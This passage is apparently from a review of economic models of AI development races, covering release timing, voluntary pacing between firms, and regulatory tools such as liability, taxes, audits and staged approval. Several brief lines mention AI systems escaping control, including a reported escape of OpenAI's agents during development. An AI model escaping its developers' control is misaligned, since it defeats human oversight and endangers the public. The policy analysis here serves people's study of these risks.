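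In the two-firm case, A and B sell products that share the same possible flaw, and the test is perfect. If one firm releases first, it keeps 80% of the market after the other enters. If both wait, each has a 45% chance of getting half the market in the second period, so each expects 22.5. If only A releases, it expects −10 in the first period and 0.45 × 80 = 36 in the second, for a total of 26, while B expects 9. If both release, they split the first-period loss and each expects 17.5 in total.

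| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 22.5, 22.5 | 9, 26 |
| **A releases** | 26, 9 | 17.5, 17.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both firms release early only to avoid being second. They would lose no information by waiting, because the test is perfect.

The advantage of going first is worth something only if both products turn out to be safe, since otherwise there is no rival to keep out. In the example it is worth 30 (the difference between 80% and half of the market) times the chance that both are safe. Early release costs a firm 10 if it goes alone and 5 if both go. So:

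- If the expected gain is above 10, each firm releases whatever the other does.
- If it is between 5 and 10, each firm wants to do what the other does. This is the race driven by fear of missing out.
- If it is below 5, both wait.

When any flaw would affect both products, the chance that both are safe is 45% and the gain is 13.5. When the risks are independent, the chance is 20% and the gain is about 6, so the firms race only if they expect each other to. Similar products therefore make a race more likely. Choi and colleagues consider this a real concern because developers adapt so many AI systems from a few underlying models.

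The fear of missing out in this example depends on the questionable assumption that when both firms release, each pays half as much for a disaster because it serves half the customers. That makes sense for a product that harms its users one by one, but less sense for a system that escapes control, which could do the same damage whatever its market share. If each firm had to pay the full 100, releasing alongside a rival would cost it 32.5 in the first period instead of 5, and one firm's release would deter the other from releasing.

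### When firms wait too long

With a weaker test, the opposite problem can appear. Suppose the shared flaw has a 60% probability, the test catches 70% of unsafe products, and the first firm keeps only 60% of the market. If both firms release, each expects 10. If only one releases, it expects 4, while the firm that waits learns from the release whether its own product is safe and expects 16. If both wait and rely on their own tests, each expects 4.7. Waiting is better whatever the other firm does, so both wait, and each expects less than half of the 10 it would expect if both released.

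Choi and colleagues map where each problem can occur when the two periods count equally and a disaster costs a firm one period's profit. They assume here that firms settle on the better outcome if two are possible. The result depends on how likely a product is to be unsafe and how much of the market the first firm keeps.

| Chance that a product is unsafe | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| 55% | A race to the bottom if the first firm keeps over 61% of the market, otherwise too little early release |
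| 60% | The same, with a threshold of 75% |
| 65% | The same, with a threshold of 93% |
| 67% to 73% | Too little early release |
| Above 73% | None, since both firms wait and gain by it |

Races can occur in more of these cases if firms may also race from fear of missing out. Below 50%, immediate release is profitable even over a single period, so two firms acting together would also release immediately. Any harm to the public in that range comes from firms not paying for the damage they cause, so ending their rivalry would not help.

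"Too little" here means less than would maximize the firms' joint profit. In the last example, waiting is better for society if a disaster would do more than about 1.4 times as much harm as the good a safe product does in one period. The model also assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm. If it doesn't, there is much less reason to release a product to learn about it. For the most serious AI risks, free-riding on a rival's experiment is probably not what governments should worry about.

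The thresholds in the table show how much depends on the first-mover advantage. Besides customer habits and data, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists access to the best talent and the chance to set industry standards as sources of this advantage. Choi and colleagues add the cost of scale, since the computation used to train the largest models has grown about tenfold a year for a decade and a market of a given size can therefore support fewer developers over time. They also cite work by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright which suggests that user data may be a weaker advantage when rivals can get the same data or when a model soon stops learning much from it. Nobody has measured the share that a first mover in AI would keep.

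### What liability leaves undone

Liability that meets the condition in the first section does not reduce the advantage of going first. Suppose the 100 that each firm paid in the prisoner's dilemma above already met that condition. The firms would still release, although waiting would be better for them jointly and for the public. A liability above 131 would stop them in this example. But a court would have to know the size of the first-mover advantage to set that figure, and the firms would have to be able to pay it.

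Governments could instead try to reduce the first-mover advantage, for instance by supporting models that anyone can download, or make AI systems less alike by giving academic researchers more computing power and data. Choi and colleagues favour both, with direct regulation as the fallback. A rule on release can work without changing what firms expect of each other, but the regulator must be able to judge when a product is safe enough. In this model, even the firm can't be certain of that until it releases the product.

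### When competition serves consumers

The usual case for competition still applies. El Món's *El càrtel de la prudència?*, a Catalan opinion article on AI companies' proposals to slow down together, argues that less rivalry could delay models by six months, reduce investment and make it harder for a newcomer to displace the leaders. It recommends keeping the rivalry but changing the incentives through compulsory independent evaluations, minimum safety requirements and liability for harm. This is compatible with a common rule that limits danger and leaves firms free to compete on everything else.

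Competition can also make products safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety is hard to separate from quality, so firms competing for customers should spend a lot on preventing many kinds of accident. The paper makes an exception for catastrophic risks, which it says frontier developers neglect.

Some models do not include a race. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a firm's private investment in safety does not depend on other firms' private investment, so cuts by one firm don't lead others to cut. *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI and renewable energy, describes how competition can lower a developer's earnings from each further improvement, which gives it less reason to scale up. Where the potential market is large, demand still drives the developer's decision.

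Much of the disagreement between these models comes from differences in what the winner gets. If developers share a market, rivalry reduces the profit from moving faster. In the models of racing, the first firm takes a lasting prize from the others, so rivalry makes speed more valuable. Without that prize, the firms don't race. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms with a perfect test would both wait if the first firm kept only half the market. Racing also requires that firms don't bear all of the danger they add, either because it falls on outsiders or because rivals share it.

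Choi and colleagues also modeled competition that cuts profits and benefits consumers, as it does in textbooks. This made both firms less eager to release early. But where the first-mover advantage was fairly large, it also made a race to the bottom possible under more conditions, because it reduced the value of early release to the two firms together more than to each firm alone. Lower prices would not necessarily make up for premature release.

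### Would fewer firms be safer?

Mergers look like a remedy in both models. In the budget example, going from five firms to two cuts the risk from 29% to 20%. In the release example with a perfect test, a merged firm would expect a payoff of 45 from waiting and 35 from releasing, so it would wait. Gan finds a larger effect in a calibrated scenario, where the risk is 75% with three labs and 53% with two.

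Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, whereas in Gan's model every new lab brings its own computing power. Gan also shows that the effect of more labs on racing depends on whether each one adds its own danger. If the total danger at a given speed is the same for any number of labs, each lab is responsible for less of it as more join, and races harder. If every lab adds its own danger, each may eventually slow down as more join. When the prize is worth three times a lab's other business, the contest pushes each lab no harder with five labs than with two. Total risk still rises with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which go up to five, because there are more sources of danger.

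But a merger does not make the remaining firm pay for harm to outsiders, and it exposes everyone to the same flaws. Choi and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's warning about "single points of failure", where a fault in one widely used model could disrupt banks, hospitals and cybersecurity at once. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* relays a warning that a company with a decisive lead could turn economic dominance into political control. Neither model includes these dangers, so neither can show that two firms are better than five overall.

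Consolidation may happen whether or not governments want it. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the railway industry could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A crash would also leave the survivors with less money. In the budget example, the risk with two poorly funded firms is 23%, which is lower than with five rich firms but higher than with two rich ones. A government that relied on consolidation would still have to make the remaining firms pay for the harm they cause and check their products before release, and it would have fewer alternatives if one of them refused.

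## Models in which firms slow down without a regulator

In most of the race models above, each firm chooses only once. Real companies release new AI models every few months and adjust to what their rivals release. They also share an interest in avoiding a disaster large enough to put all of them out of business. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that rivals who share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome can restrain each other. If AI companies can do that, their inability to bind one another matters much less, because they would slow down by choice.

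### Two firms and a safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a regulator. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total progress it has made. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

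There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below this safety line. If it rises above the line, both firms face a hazard rate *λ*, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't end the danger immediately, because a firm's existing capability stays above the line until safety research catches up. Pacing means increasing capabilities only as fast as safety work can match, so here a firm paces by moving along the line at speed *g*.

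Until a disaster happens, each firm earns profit at the rate

exp(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability).

The number *α* measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* measures how much its rival's progress lowers that profit. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

Take *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, and let one unit of time be a decade. Two firms that start level then see their profits grow by about 10% a year if both race and 5% a year if both pace, and they discount the future by about 30% a year. If they start on the safety line and pace forever, each firm's expected profits are worth

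1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40,

which means 0.40 decades, or four years, of its current profit. If both race forever, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the line, each gets

1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) = 1/(2 + *λ*).

That comes to about 0.43 at a hazard of 0.3 and 0.34 at a hazard of 0.9.

### The two cutoffs

Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together when the hazard is at least the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). In the example this is 0.5, or 5% a year. Below that, no promise to pace can last, because a firm that races forever gets at least the racing value whatever its rival does. At a hazard of 0.3, for example, that is more than the firm could get from pacing.

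The higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, applies to a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down. If the leader drops to the speed of safety research, it loses growth at this rate but avoids the hazard for a while. When the hazard is above that rate (1 in the example), the leader does better by slowing down, even though the rival does not.

Suppose the leader is on the safety line and one year of full-speed progress ahead. It can race at once or pace for the two years its rival needs to catch up. The outcome after that depends on the rival. The table gives the leader's payoff in each case.

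| Hazard | Leader races at once | Leader paces until caught, then both race | Leader paces until caught, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

At 0.3 the leader races, and at 1.2 it slows down, regardless of what it expects its rival to do. At 0.9 it slows down only if it expects the rival to do the same, which makes this case an assurance game played over years.

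*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Firms between the two cutoffs would say the same. A profit-seeking firm below the lower cutoff would not want a pause even on those terms, though it might say it did.

When the hazard is above the higher cutoff, racing in every situation can't be an equilibrium strategy. A threat to race no matter what isn't credible, because a firm that found itself ahead would prefer to slow down. This doesn't prove that every equilibrium is safe. If two firms are exactly level and one is certain to race, the other can't lower the risk by slowing down alone.

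Between the cutoffs, both firms keep pacing because if either speeds up, both will race forever. This threat is credible because each firm's best reply to racing is to race. But pacing works only if the firms haven't already gone too far. At a hazard of 0.9, two level firms above the line will pause for up to 15 months while safety research catches up. If it would take longer, they prefer to race forever, because during the pause they would still be exposed to the danger and would earn less than they could.

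### What makes restraint easier

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because the firms then give up less growth by pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and a hazard of 0.9 now rules out universal racing. At *g* = 0.75, the cutoffs are 0.25 and 0.5, and firms facing a hazard of 0.3 could sustain pacing.

When the hazard grows with distance above the line, faster safety research makes racing less dangerous because it keeps a racing firm closer to the line. It also means that a firm gives up less by pacing, and Fudenberg and Koh find that this second effect is larger. Even so, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety research comes to full speed.

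Patience makes no difference to the cutoffs if the hazard is constant. If the hazard rises with distance, the worst danger comes late in the race, and patient firms give those years more weight. Suppose the hazard climbs steadily from zero, at a pace that makes racing as unattractive to firms with *r* = 3 as a constant hazard of 0.9 would. For more patient firms, with *r* = 2, the same race is as unattractive as one with a constant hazard of 1.12, which is above the higher cutoff.

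Oddly, stronger rivalry also helps, because each firm loses more from its rival's progress and so gains less extra profit when both race. Raising *β* from 1 to 1.5 reduces the lower cutoff to 0.25. A higher *α*, which makes a firm's own progress more profitable, raises both cutoffs.

### Progress that rivals can't see

The threat to resume racing works only if firms notice when a rival speeds up. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag *L* between building a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to earn money and create danger. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* and keeps it after its rival finds out.

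In the example with a hazard of 0.9, secretly racing is worth about

0.417 − 0.072 exp(−2.4*L*).

With no lag this is 0.345, below the 0.40 from pacing. It rises to 0.40 at a lag of 0.61, or about six years, and pacing collapses if the lag is longer. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing holds only if the lag is no more than about ten months. If profits, dangers and research all moved ten times as fast, the two limits would be seven months and one month.

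Disclosure can therefore sometimes replace a limit on speed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by having evaluators from an outside group such as METR work inside the company. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability usually makes a race more dangerous, but firms in their model choose only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to cut. When firms can respond to each other, they can also use information to punish cheating.

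The same reasoning appears in work on agreements between states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that near-real-time checks make an agreement more stable because a state that cheats has little time to build a large lead.

But disclosure has no effect below the lower cutoff, where firms would race even if they could see each other's actions. Above it, disclosure makes pacing possible, but in the model with a lag, joint racing also remains an equilibrium, however short the lag is.

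### When faster news backfires

Speeding up disclosure can do harm if the firms distrust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that race at full speed until they stop for good. The danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. The argument extends to more than two firms.

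Delays in learning that a rival has stopped undermine voluntary slowdowns. In one example, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and racing forever is worth about 1.2, yet racing forever is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. With faster news and full trust, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second.

If each firm sees only a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all, the outcome depends on how long it takes to learn that the rival has stopped. When the news takes two units of time on average, the firms may stop together or race forever. When it takes 1.25 units, they race forever in every equilibrium, because the wait for proof that the other has stopped is now short enough to be tempting. Stopping first becomes attractive enough to rule out endless racing only when the delay falls below about two-thirds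 of a unit.

The firms in this example need very little trust in each other to stop, because stopping is worth much more to them than racing. Firms with less to gain from stopping would need more trust. A modest improvement in monitoring might not help firms that expect the worst of each other.

### How companies could build trust

Askell and colleagues are more hopeful about trust, partly because they expect it to be self-reinforcing. If one company visibly trusts another more, the other has a reason to trust it in return, and a visible loss of trust spreads in the same way. Some forgiveness is useful because it keeps a single misunderstanding from causing one loss of trust after another.

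They recommend four things:

- correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests are more opposed than they are;
- joint research on safety, within the limits of antitrust law;
- opening more of AI development to outside oversight;
- rewards and penalties tied to safety standards, which could include early access to new computing hardware.

Companies can open up in stages, each going a little further as the others follow, so that none risks much at any step. Full openness is not the aim, because some code and data are private and some systems are easy to misuse.

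Repeated interaction should also help, since a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later. Askell and colleagues warn that this protection weakens if progress is very fast or comes in leaps. A company that suddenly gets years ahead has little to fear from retaliation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms cannot make such a leap because their speed is capped at 1.

It can also be harder to tell whether a company has kept a real agreement than to compare speeds on a model's scale, and a company may neglect safety without meaning to. Askell and colleagues point out that the American nuclear industry's self-regulation, widely thought better than the chemical industry's, is backed by a government regulator.

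Companies could also make winning less important by agreeing in advance to share the winner's gains. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, such an agreement can in theory guarantee full safety and raise every firm's expected payoff, provided no firm is clearly ahead yet. The agreement would still depend on courts to make the winner pay.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

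Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's main model agree on the hazard. Suppose instead that one puts it at 0.9 and the other at 0.3. The second firm expects a payoff of 0.43 from racing and 0.40 from pacing, so it races however worried the first firm is. Askell and colleagues see the same problem, since a cautious company has less reason to cooperate if it expects a less cautious one to cheat. The heads of AI companies differ on the risk, at least in their public statements. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero".

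With more firms, it is more likely that at least one is unworried or untrustworthy. If a firm is 90% sure that each of four rivals will slow down, and their choices are independent, it can be only 66% sure that all four will. That is less than the 75% needed in the first section's assurance game. One firm slowing down also does not necessarily lead the others to slow down as much. In Gan's three-lab scenario, one lab cuts research from 50% of its resources to 0.06%, the level the labs would choose together, but the other two cut theirs only to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

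Whether firms slow down also depends on how much they gain by coming first. Tan's suicide region depends on nearly all the gains going to the winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep earning when they are behind, and one firm's restraint can lead the other to hold back too. Their result is a poor guide to how AI firms will behave if AI markets turn out to be closer to winner-takes-all.

These models also assume that firms care only about profit, and the cutoffs are high under that assumption. Hinton's 2024 estimate of the risk of extinction amounts to an average hazard of less than 1% a year. Two profit-seeking firms that accepted this estimate would race if racing added even one percentage point a year to their growth. The comparison is rough, because the hazard during an all-out race could be far above the average.

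People who run companies presumably care about more than profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms take any of the wider damage into account. The LessWrong essay shows how much difference this could make. In its model, restraint is a best reply to restraint when

chance of disaster > value of winning ÷ (value of winning + harm from disaster).

The chance of disaster has to be above 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, but only about 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay concludes that an agreement wouldn't strictly need enforcement, only good verification. But it values a joint pause at zero, the same as nothing happening, so it leaves out profits that companies could earn by continuing safely. Personal stakes can also favour speed. A commenter pointed out that a leader who expects advanced AI to cure ageing may believe a delay would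 mean their own death.

Cooperation between firms can also be unsafe. When firms are patient and the hazard is fairly low, Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in which two firms take turns at risky development, which leaves both better off than pacing does. Everyone else bears the risk. Nothing in the model restrains a firm from harms that would leave its own business intact, such as helping criminals defraud people who are not its customers.

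### What is left for government

Between the cutoffs, a temporary government rule might be enough to keep firms pacing. Two firms racing at a hazard of 0.9 get 0.34 each. They would get 0.40 each by pacing, but neither can reach that outcome alone. A common rule could hold both to the safety line. After it lapsed, neither would have a reason to speed up, as long as each could see what the other was building and expected it to keep pacing.

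Disclosure would therefore have to cover capabilities inside the company as well as released products, and someone would have to check it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about states, distinguishes verification, which lets each side see what the other is doing, from enforcement, which makes cheating less attractive. Verification may be enough between the cutoffs, but below the lower cutoff, a government that wants firms to slow down has to impose a limit or change how much they gain from racing.

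It would often have good reason to. At a hazard of 0.3, the two firms together gain about 0.07 by racing instead of pacing, which equals eight months of one firm's starting profit. If a disaster cost outsiders more than about eight years of that profit, their expected loss would exceed the firms' gain, even if the public discounted the future as heavily as the firms do. Users could gain enough from faster progress to make racing worthwhile overall, but the firms would race either way.

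## Which rules change the race in the models

A government could try to reduce the danger from racing without limiting how fast companies develop AI. It could make them spend more on safety, tax them for the harm they might do, audit them, or require approval before release. Each of these may help, but companies will keep racing if arriving early is still worth as much to them.

### Limits on speed and spending on safety

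Gan compares several rules in the three-lab scenario mentioned above. The scenario covers a critical period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to put into capabilities research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Finishing early makes a lab more likely to win a commercial prize, but going slowly lets it learn more about safety before it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the payoffs of all three.

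The common rule in this model sets one research share for every lab, at the level that gives the labs the highest joint payoff.

| Rule | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% (rivals 35%) | 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| Every lab spends 25% on safety | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
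| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

When every lab has to spend five times as much on safety, the risk falls, but the labs also race harder because delay protects them less. They put all their remaining computing power into research and leave none for customers. If the common rule also applied, the same safety spending would bring the risk down to 4.1%, only slightly lower than under the common rule alone.

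The common rule does so well because it nearly stops capability research for almost six years. A milder limit, with at most a year's delay, has a much smaller advantage. The risk is then 47%, compared with 53.6% under the safety requirement.

### The prize and the shared danger

In Gan's scenario, labs that act together lose only 0.25% of their payoff from a month's delay. They therefore keep slowing down until another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) by less than 0.25 percentage points.

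A lab that acts alone has two more reasons to hurry. It produces only a third of the danger, so its own delay removes only a third as much. It also loses ground in the contest for the prize, which costs it another 2.5% of its payoff for each month. It therefore accepts a further month only if the same delay by all three labs would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least

*nr* + *κ*(*n* − 1)*v* = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%.

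Here *n* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and *v* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The result is 33 times the figure for labs that act together.

If the prize went to a lab at random, the labs would put only 0.33% of their computing power into research, and the risk would be 12%. If they still competed for the prize but each bore the full danger of its own research, they would put in 3.1%, and the risk would be 33%. Either change closes most of the gap between racing and the common rule, because the effects of the contest and the ignored danger multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates gives every benefit of speed three times as much weight relative to that danger. Gan attributes 91% of the gap to the contest if the contest is removed first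 and 39% if it is removed second, an average of 65%.

In principle, a government could remove both forces without limiting speed by requiring every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the whole danger that its research added, so the labs would choose the same pace as under the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it reaches foreign rivals. The model counts only the danger of losing control of AI, not what criminals might do with the published findings.

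A tax on speed could work too. Gan doesn't calculate one, but the formulas imply that the three labs would choose the common rule's pace if the tax took a further 2.7% of a lab's payoff for each month of earlier arrival. The government would have to know how much a head start is worth to set that rate, whereas to enforce a limit it would only have to measure how much computing power goes into research.

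### Pledges and audits

One lab's restraint achieves little, mostly because that lab creates only a third of the danger. If its rivals didn't respond at all, the risk would still fall to 61%, so their partial slowdown accounts for only four percentage points of the reduction.

A pledge by all three labs to keep to the common rule's pace wouldn't hold either. By Gan's formulas, if one lab secretly went at full speed, its chance of winning the prize would rise from a third to 96% and its expected payoff would rise by about 40%, while the risk of catastrophe would go from 6% to 39%.

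Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and outside audits, and concludes that it won't slow the race. The labs can still choose their own speed, and they gain as much from speed as before. The audits may still lower the risk by improving safety work, but the labs would offset part of the benefit by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% after the labs sped up.

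This verdict depends partly on the model's assumption that labs choose one speed for the whole period and can't react to each other. Under that assumption, nothing an auditor discovers could change their behaviour. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can retaliate, disclosure can make pacing possible. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals might never see them.

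Penalties can make voluntary pledges more effective. Punishing every unsafe firm would also discourage worthwhile risks, but *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* reports that sanctions avoid this if they apply only where firms have made a voluntary commitment, and that they still greatly reduce unsafe behaviour where regulation is useful. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* finds that rewards that help careful firms go faster, such as shared knowledge or staff, also avoid this drawback. Neither result accounts for harm to the public, so the drawback of punishing every unsafe firm is probably smaller than they suggest.

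### How far the numbers depend on the scenario

Gan's inputs are assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, then calculated how decisive a head start must be to make them do so. The prize therefore plays a large role partly because Gan assumed such a fast race.

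| Change to the scenario | Risk when labs race | Risk under the common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 5.8% |
| A head start is half as decisive | 49% | 5.8% |
| Full speed carries a 25% risk | 25% | 3.8% |
| Full speed takes 9 months | 77% | 9.8% |
| Full speed takes 36 months | 66% | 3.8% |
| Safety research is twice as productive | 44% | 3.5% |

The common rule is much safer in every row, but the explanation for the race depends on how risky full speed is. At a 25% risk, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average, and the shared danger matters more. Below about 12%, impatience and the shared danger are enough to make the labs race at full speed without any prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although those estimates aren't specific to an all-out race.

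The most important assumption is that labs learn to make AI safer over time. If they didn't, a slowdown would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule wouldn't slow them. Gan assumes that a month of safety research achieves as much early in the period as late in it. If researchers need more capable models to make progress on safety, an early slowdown would achieve less than it does in the table.

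The common rule also maximises only the labs' payoff, so the best pace for the public could be slower or faster.

### When a weak rule makes things worse

Many companies build products on models they buy from a frontier developer. A hospital supplier, for example, might adapt a general model to read medical records. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety rule on such a supplier can make the product less safe than no rule at all, even though the supplier may seem the sensible company to regulate because it knows how people will use the product.

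In the basic example, rescaled here to whole numbers, a lab builds a model and a specialist adapts it. Each firm earns 1 for every point of safety in the finished product and pays *x*²/100 to add *x* points. Without regulation, each adds 50 points.

Now suppose the law requires 80 points of safety in the finished product, which already has 100, and makes the specialist solely responsible for meeting that requirement. The lab can then stop adding safety, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The lab's payoff rises from 75 to 80, and the product's safety falls from 100 to 80.

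| Rule | Lab adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Lab's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Specialist must reach 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 16 |
| Specialist must reach 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 | −24 |
| Lab must add 60 | 60 | 50 | 110 | 74 | 85 |
| Lab must add 100, specialist must reach 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The specialist stays in business despite the −24 in the table because it also earns 75 from the product's performance, which the table leaves out. In this example, a requirement on the specialist below 75 changes nothing, one between 75 and 100 reduces safety, and one above 100 improves it. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs rise with the square of effort, as they do here, and both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation, some weak rule will reduce safety. A rule on the lab alone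 never does.

Governments can avoid the problem by requiring each firm to do more than it already does. If safety and performance don't affect each other's costs too strongly, a small increase makes both firms better off. Each would like to do more if it were sure the other would too, and the law provides that assurance.

To use this result, a regulator has to know how safe products would be without the rule. The model also has only one lab, so it leaves out racing. And it assumes the specialist can make up for whatever the lab neglects. A hospital supplier can check an AI system's medical advice, but it probably can't fix a system that tries to escape control, so for dangers like that the duty has to fall on the lab.

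### Taxes and staged approval

Economists often recommend taxing a harmful activity by the amount of harm it does. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports taxes on particular AI harms as an addition to other rules, partly because the taxes would help pay for regulators. It warns that the harm is hard to measure and that companies may influence the tax or escape it.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) adds the problem that developers and regulators disagree about the danger. Suppose a product would earn its developer 100 and might do 1,000 of harm to other people. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 20%, so it expects a loss of 200 and wants the product kept off the market. The developer puts the chance at 5%. If it must pay for any harm, it expects to pay 50 and releases the product. Even a developer that agreed with the regulator would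 release the product if it could pay at most 300, because it would expect to pay only 60.

An advance tax of 200, based on the regulator's own estimate, would stop this release. The tax works less well when the developer can first test the product on a limited number of users. The test does some harm but reveals how dangerous the product is. A developer that expects good results wants a bigger test than the regulator does. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers, a developer that sees twice the benefit for the same cost will test on four times as many people.

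The tax would therefore have to be higher for optimists. But the regulator can't observe what a developer believes, and every developer would claim to be worried in order to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues propose approval in two stages instead:

1. If the regulator expects the product to do more good than harm, it allows full release. Otherwise it allows only a test and limits the number of users.
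2. After the test, it decides whether to allow general release or order the developer to withdraw the product.

The regulator needs its own estimate of the danger but doesn't have to know the developer's. The scheme also works when the developer couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer exceeding the limit could achieve the same result, but it would effectively be a limit.

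The first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023) reached a different conclusion. It found that regulatory approval was not enough and recommended compulsory testing combined with liability for harm. The later version keeps compulsory testing, but its case for approval over liability is less settled and depends on how much developers and regulators actually disagree. It also depends on the regulator being right, because Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. An overcautious regulator would block good products, and this would count as a success in the model.

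The model has only one developer, so it can't show how approval affects a race. In Choi and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where two firms release untested products only to avoid coming second, a compulsory test would make both wait. But the firms could still race to be ready for the test. Approval before release also comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents.

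### How early to regulate

Regulators usually know least about a technology when it is new. They could wait for evidence of harm, or start with strict rules and relax them if no harm appears. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes a case for starting with strict rules when harm would be large and hard to reverse.

In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. In their example, the chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20%, and if it is dangerous, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls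 to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

The best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt first and the others follow as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%. By the model's formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones should wait longer. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and the loss from a short delay is small compared with very large future gains. The result reverses if the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces.

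In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The right tax for a sector depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance that the sector can't reverse its adoption, and the lasting harm to others. A single tax on all sectors would slow adoption but couldn't change the order in which sectors adopt. Social media companies, for example, might profit from AI disinformation that damages democracy, so they could be among the first to adopt even with a tax. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough, and leaving other sectors free to adopt it.

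The dates are only illustrations, and they depend on the assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly from use, some early adoption is worthwhile. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a model in which learning from use justifies faster adoption, provided people can reverse it.

In this model, the new technology also keeps improving at the same rate even if nobody is allowed to use it. A ban on dangerous uses might reduce the profits that AI companies are racing for, but the model doesn't include that effect. To prevent a disaster inside a lab, early regulation has to cover development as well as use.

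### Making regulators enforce the rules

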